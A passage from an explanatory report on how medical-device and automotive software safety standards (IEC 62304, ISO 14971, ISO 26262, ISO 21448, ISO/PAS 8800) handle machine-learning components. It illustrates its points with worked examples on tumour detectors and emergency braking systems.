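| Review the faults its supplier publishes | Read the bug list | The supplier cannot list every tumour it will miss |
| Assess the risks of changes | Start from the release notes | Every weight may have changed |

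The top three duties apply well to learned models. The review of published faults is less useful, because a supplier may not regard a single missed tumour as a fault. Stirbu and colleagues therefore also ask for documentation of the model's input data, algorithm and outputs, and recommend a validation data set if available. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* similarly concludes that suppliers of open-source language models would have to provide more documentation.

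The proposal also creates an odd incentive to download a network rather than train one. The standard's design and implementation duties do not apply to SOUP, so a company that trains its own network must document a detailed design, while one that downloads an identical network need not. The second company probably knows less about the network. It may not know whether the supplier trained the network on some of the public mammograms the company plans to use for testing, which would make the test score too high.

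Treating a pretrained model as SOUP is therefore a reasonable way to manage its integration, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about what the model learned. The company also becomes responsible for training if it retrains the model on its own mammograms.

### When a hospital reports a missed tumour

Clause 9 requires makers to report and investigate problems, tell the people affected, make any change through change control, look for trends, and verify that the problem is solved.

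Looking for trends may be the most useful of these steps for a network. Suppose hospitals report eight missed tumours, and six of the images came from one model of scanner. The company still can't find a faulty weight, but it can compare the network's error rates on that scanner and on others. If the scanner is the problem, the company can collect more images from that model and retrain the network.

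Verifying the repair is harder, because the company needs new images from the same scanner and must also test for regressions on other scanners. The standard allows both but does not specify how many images would be enough.

### The second edition

The committee revising IEC 62304 abandoned an earlier attempt at a second edition. Its new committee draft, from 2025, received almost 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected another committee draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028, and publication perhaps in 2029. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the 2025 draft replaces the three classes with two levels, and the higher level covers the current classes B and C.

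*BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software*, a project page from the British standards body BSI, gives a proposed scope that explicitly includes health software with machine learning but excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI. A note states that training data has its own life cycle and refers users to other standards for guidance.

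On that wording, the second edition would cover the code that runs the tumour detector and the control of its versions, but not whether the training images included enough women with dense breast tissue, or whether the network had learned to recognise tumours rather than a hospital's label in the corner of the image. International regulators are drafting separate guidance, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026).

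### Risk management for learned components

IEC 62304 relies on another standard, ISO 14971, for risk management. Under ISO 14971, makers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce risks that are too high. They should favor a safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings.

AAMI/BS 34971, a joint American and British guide from 2023, applies this process to machine learning. It keeps the steps of ISO 14971 and adds causes of harm for makers to consider, including biased data and users who trust the output too much. In June 2026, ISO published a specification on the same subject, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026).

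A made-up calculation shows why excessive trust matters. Suppose 600 of 100,000 screened women have cancer, and the network misses 20% of the cancers. As a protective measure, a radiologist also reads every picture and, working alone, would miss 25%. If their misses were independent, the number missed by both would be

600 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 30

But if the radiologist looks less carefully at pictures the network has left unmarked, and misses 60% of the cancers in them, the number is

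600 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 72

The company can estimate the network's 20% from stored pictures. To estimate the 60%, it has to study radiologists using the product.

### Changes approved in advance

FDA explained in 2019 that a software change may require a new submission in the United States if it significantly affects a device's clinical function or performance. This could slow retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA approve a described range of future changes when it authorises the device.

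The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Adding two smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification, after tests show equivalent performance | Adding a heat-sensing camera that the plan did not mention |
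| Software that warns when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the plan covers the change, but the company did not follow the agreed test method, so it cannot rely on the plan.

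For the patient monitor, the company must compare each update with the original device. This matters if it updates the model often. Suppose the original detects 90% of unstable patients, and the margin allows a loss of two percentage points. If the company compared each version only with the one before, five updates could reduce detection to

90 − 5 × 2 = 80%

Comparing every version with the original keeps the limit at 88%, apart from statistical error in the tests. A new version could still meet that limit on average but be worse for one group of patients, so the guidance also includes questions about how the company will test high-risk groups and whether it can restore an earlier version.

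These plans suit learned components better than change control that relies on tracing what an edit could affect. The company doesn't have to predict how retraining will change each output, but it must decide beforehand which test results would make the new version unacceptable. The agency doesn't review each update before release, so it relies on the company to run the tests properly. The August 2025 version of the guidance is also final. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, supports such plans too, but they are not yet part of UK device law, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*.

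The FDA published its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), as a draft in January 2025. It recommends what companies should submit and how they might manage a device from design to use. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalising it was a top priority for the coming fiscal year.

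### A trial with 106,000 women

IEC 62304 does not require clinical evidence, though regulators can require it under other rules. A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening shows what such evidence can add. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) compared readings by radiologists using AI with the usual reading by two radiologists without it. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one kind of reading or the other.

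Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

This is much better evidence of benefit than a file of weights and review minutes. The result reflects the radiologists' behaviour as well as the network's, so it includes any harm from radiologists trusting the network too much. A missed cancer counts as a miss whether the network, the display software or the radiologist caused it. Devices without reported clinical validation have had more recalls, although differences in hardware may explain part of that gap.

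A trial cannot replace the checks in IEC 62304, however. Suppose a software fault occasionally displays the network's marks on the wrong woman's picture. If about 53,000 women were in the AI group and the fault never occurred, the rule for failure-free tests would only put its rate below

3 / 53,000 ≈ 1 in 17,700

A programme that screened a million women could still have up to about 57 such mix-ups. Code review and tests of how the software matches images to patients are much better ways to find this fault, and IEC 62304 already provides for both.

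The average also does not show which women the network works poorly for, or how it would perform with other scanners and populations. The Epic sepsis model performed considerably worse when outside researchers tested it than its developer had reported.

Updates create a further difficulty, because a company could retrain its network several times in the period the researchers had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings. The company can test each new version on stored pictures from the trial if it has not trained on them. That would show whether the network still marks the same cancers, but not whether radiologists would respond to its new marks in the same way.

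## How far ISO 26262 reaches in road vehicles

ISO 26262 is more specific than IEC 62304 about how to build software. It recommends particular methods for each level of risk, so engineers can check which ones still work on a neural network.

### Rating a hazard

Engineers first rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could still avoid harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the classes.

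| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No injuries | | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
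| 4 | | High probability | |

A table in the standard turns each combination into a level from A to D. When none of the classes is 0, adding the three numbers gives the same result:

10 = level D, 9 = level C, 8 = level B, 7 = level A, 6 or less = QM

QM stands for quality management. It means that the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough and ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures.

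Suppose an emergency braking system brakes hard for no reason on a motorway, with a lorry close behind. The collision could kill someone (S3), cars are fairly often in this position (E3), and the driver has no time to react (C3). The ratings add up to 9, so the hazard gets level C. If drivers could normally cancel the braking in time, controllability would be C2 and the level would fall to B.

This rating applies only to malfunctions, because ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour". That definition covers a coding mistake that triggers the brakes, but not a detector that works as built and still misses a pedestrian in a dark coat. It also excludes much of what went wrong in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history by design.

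### Which methods work on a network

Part 6 of the standard covers software. For each level, it marks each method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. At level C, for example, it highly recommends graceful degradation, which means giving up less important functions to protect critical ones. At level D, it also highly recommends running independent versions in parallel.

Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 techniques they counted in Part 6 of the 2011 edition. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only for single units within a conventional design, so they focused on the 34 that apply to units.

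| Technique | Does it apply to a network? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing values at the limits of a range | Yes | The tester doesn't need to know how the unit works |
| Injecting faults | Yes | Testers can break links or change weights at random |
| Walking through the code with colleagues | After adaptation | People can't follow a network's reasoning |
| Never reusing a variable name | No | A network has no variable names |

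About 40% of the techniques did not apply at all. Many of these were written for languages such as C, and Salay and colleagues note that they also fit some conventional programming styles poorly. Part of the mismatch therefore has nothing to do with learning. They suggest that the standard should state each technique's purpose, such as making the software easier to understand, and let developers choose how to achieve it.

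Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, read the same analysis as showing that 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques are usable, directly or after adaptation. They caution that the analysis did not examine how well these techniques deal with the new kinds of failure. For example, a team can test a pedestrian detector thoroughly with injected faults and still not find out that it misses people in dark coats.

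Salay and colleagues identified five areas of conflict, including the list of techniques. Two others were that training introduces its own kinds of fault and that a set of examples replaces a complete specification. They also objected to the definition of a hazard, because a driver who trusts automated steering too much may stop watching the road and gradually lose the skill to take over. This can cause a crash without any malfunction.

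The remaining conflict is over how much of the system is learned. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to divide software into small parts with separate jobs, which assessors can examine one at a time. An end-to-end design replaces these parts with a single network. The network may develop internal parts of its own, but retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange them. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end designs.

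### Rewriting Part 6 for machine learning

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through Part 6 requirement by requirement in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* and proposed changes. They counted 83 methods this time, and the extra eight are probably the coding guidelines. They also calculated what share of the verification and testing methods would still apply if engineers lacked either a specification or a readable implementation, giving highly recommended methods double weight.

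| | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A hand-coded pedestrian detector would belong in the top row, and the ACAS Xu networks in the bottom row. Lack of a specification hinders testing much more than the use of a network does, while unreadable weights mainly hinder verification methods such as inspection.

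A learned pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but their scores for each problem alone set an upper limit. A method that works with both problems must also work with either one alone, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can still apply.

Their proposed requirements try to recover some of what is lost. The main ones are:

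- Use machine learning only if conventional programming cannot acceptably meet the safety requirement.
- Write the strongest partial specification possible, together with requirements for the data.
- Check the data against those requirements and estimate what they leave uncertain.
- Choose the most understandable type of model that can do the job, and justify any other choice in the safety case.
- Show that every feature the model uses is causally related to the answer.
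- Find out whether the model passed or failed each test for the right reason.

The last two requirements are especially hard to meet because they depend on methods for explaining a network's decisions, and those methods were still immature in 2018.

Salay and Czarnecki also noticed a conflict over test failures. They read Part 6 as treating each failed test as serious, even at level A, because engineers can in principle eliminate every software error on an input they have already tested. A detector that missed 1% of 200,000 test pictures would leave its team with 2,000 failures to assess. But the standard accepts a very low failure rate for hardware, because nobody can eliminate random faults.

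ISO 26262 does not yet include these proposals. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) was reviewed in 2024 and is still the current edition. Similar ideas appear in two companion documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

### Danger without a malfunction

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in a specification or limits on what a component can do. A triggering condition turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car.

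The standard takes its definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". Salay and colleagues had recommended a similar change. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a system that needs supervision is steering.

In its introduction, ISO (2022) acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, as people who think the failures are the same in kind would. ISO nevertheless gives them a separate standard, because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it. The standards are therefore separate because the remedies differ, and someone can accept that separation without believing that the causes differ.

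ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. These examples are made up:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | The car brakes for an adult crossing in daylight, as it did in tests | The car misses people at the edge of the picture, and the team knows it |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested a person in a bear costume, but the car would brake | Nobody has tested a person carrying a mattress, and the car would not brake |

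Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas. They can deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the system or restricting where it operates, as Waymo did for flooded roads, but they have to search for unknown ones.

### How much remains undiscovered

It is difficult to show that the unknown unsafe area is small, because very different cars can produce the same test results. Suppose each of two cars has undiscovered unsafe scenarios that together arise once every 10,000 km. Their developers drive each car 100,000 km, then successfully fix every problem they found.

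| | Car with one unsafe scenario | Car with 1,000 equally rare ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often each scenario arises | Every 10,000 km | Every 10 million km |
| Failures during the test | About 10 | About 10 |
| Different scenarios found | 1 | About 10 |
| Failure rate after the fixes | Zero | 99% of the original rate |

Both cars fail about ten times, but testing has made only one of them safer. The developers can get a hint from how often failures repeat. If the same scenario keeps causing failures, they may have found most of the problem, whereas ten failures of ten different kinds suggest that many more remain undiscovered.

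ISO 21448 handles this by having developers set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate derived from traffic statistics, and then a validation target, such as a number of hours without dangerous behaviour. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. By the rule for failure-free tests, showing this with 95% confidence would take

3 × 1,000,000 = 3 million km

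without a single such event. That is feasible for a large fleet, but the result would only limit how often unknown scenarios cause trouble, without telling anyone what they are.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest arguing instead that nearly every case relevant to safety is in the data or similar enough to something in it. Developers can extend the data by adding snow to existing pictures, for example, since snow doesn't change whether a pedestrian is there. For finding stranger cases, they cite a proposal to run two autopilots in one car and collect the scenes where the two disagree. This should find some difficult scenes with little effort, but it would miss any where both autopilots make the same mistake, as separately trained models often do.

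### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 applies mainly at the level of the car and its systems. While ISO was still developing it, Salay and Czarnecki pointed out that it had nothing like the detailed software requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills some of this gap for AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full international standard.

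The document adapts both older standards instead of replacing them. Applied to an emergency braking system with a learned detector, the division of work looks like this:

| Problem | Where engineers look |
| --- | --- |
| A coding mistake in the software that runs the network | ISO 26262, as ISO/PAS 8800 adapts it |
| The detector misses people in dark coats because the training data contained few of them | ISO 21448, as ISO/PAS 8800 extends it |
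| Deciding how dangerous a missed pedestrian would be | Hazard analysis for the whole car under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |

The data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 resemble those that Salay and Czarnecki proposed, but they go further. Developers take each data set through its own life cycle, in which they specify, design, collect, check and maintain it. They also analyse how flaws in the data could make the car unsafe. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises a two-way link between each safety requirement for the AI and the matching requirements for its data.

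Suppose the detector must find 99% of pedestrians within 50 metres at night. The team might then require 20,000 night-time pictures, a third of them showing people in dark coats. If the team links these two requirements and the detector later fails on dark coats, the team can check whether it asked for too few pictures or failed to collect what it had asked for. SMIRK's developers linked their data requirements to their detector requirements in a similar way.

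ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to monitor the AI system after release and to approve any modified version again before putting it into cars. An appendix analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, much as Salay and colleagues did. But ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular AI methods or vehicle functions, so it does not seem to have adopted their rule that engineers should use machine learning only where conventional programming is inadequate.

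The document also doesn't specify how good a detector must be. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and is changing too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers instead build their own assurance argument for each project, which is a safety case for the AI parts of the car. That seems reasonable, since a parking aid and a robotaxi need different evidence. However, assessors have to judge for themselves whether 99% is enough, as they do when they apply IEC 62304 to a tumour detector.

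Radlak and colleagues argued against a separate standard for machine learning. They wanted companies to add the new activities to the documents that ISO 26262 already requires, because engineers know that standard and because learned components have to work with conventional software. ISO has in effect compromised by creating a separate document that depends on the older standards.

### A dangerous component rated QM

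Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that companies wrongly exempt some learned components from safety analysis because ISO 26262 rates them QM. Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways but leaves them responsible for supervising it. A perception component decides whether the car is on a suitable road, and it may mistake a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway itself. The system then offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

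This event is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The sum is 6, so ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management (QM). Under ISO 21448, by contrast, developers have to assess the remaining risk if severity and controllability are both above zero, however rarely the situation arises.

The example is hypothetical, with no test results or crash data. Abbaspour and colleagues also assume for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk is too high. They therefore show only that a QM component could be dangerous.

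The rating is open to question. C2 means that drivers can normally control the situation, but here the driver's hands are off the wheel. The analysis sets no safety goal because the driver is responsible for switching the system on only where it is suitable, but the system has just indicated that the road is suitable. Rating controllability as C3, or raising severity by one class to account for a collision with oncoming traffic, would bring the sum to 7 and give the component level A.

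A higher rating would not solve the problem, though. Level A would bring in more of Part 6's methods for finding departures from the design, but this component might have no coding mistake and still be unable to tell two similar roads apart. ISO 21448 already covers that danger, which ISO 26262 was never meant to address. QM means only that malfunctions need no special measures, and the main mistake is to read it as "harmless".

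Abbaspour and colleagues go on to derive requirements for the component using ISO/PAS 8800, and their numbers show how hard it is to write good ones. One requirement asks for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another asks the component to update its confidence at least five times a second. If each update counts as a classification, ten hours would contain

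5 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 180,000 classifications

and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors instead of one. The two limits could be compatible if they count different things, but a developer would need to know which. Even one false classification in ten hours may be too many. At 100 km/h, that is one every 1,000 km, so to stay within one undesired event per million kilometres, no more than one in 1,000 of them could lead to such an event.

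### The next editions

The third edition of ISO 26262 will probably keep the restriction to malfunctions. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as change management, still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. That draft went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, which contains guidelines, went to a ballot on the same day. Work on the new Part 6 began in October 2024, according to DIN's project listing, *Road vehicles*.

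ISO has also marked the companion documents for revision, ISO 21448 in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing the latter. That February, ISO's *New work items* (2026) listed a proposed "Part 1: Definitions and concepts" for ISO/PAS 8800, which suggests that the single document will become a series.

These documents are not laws. WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle regulations, has set up a working group on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks such regulations, the European Union's representative said the group's results should not prejudge whether countries need to draft legal requirements. In April 2026 the group was still reviewing the literature, and GlobalAutoRegs lists ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 among its references.
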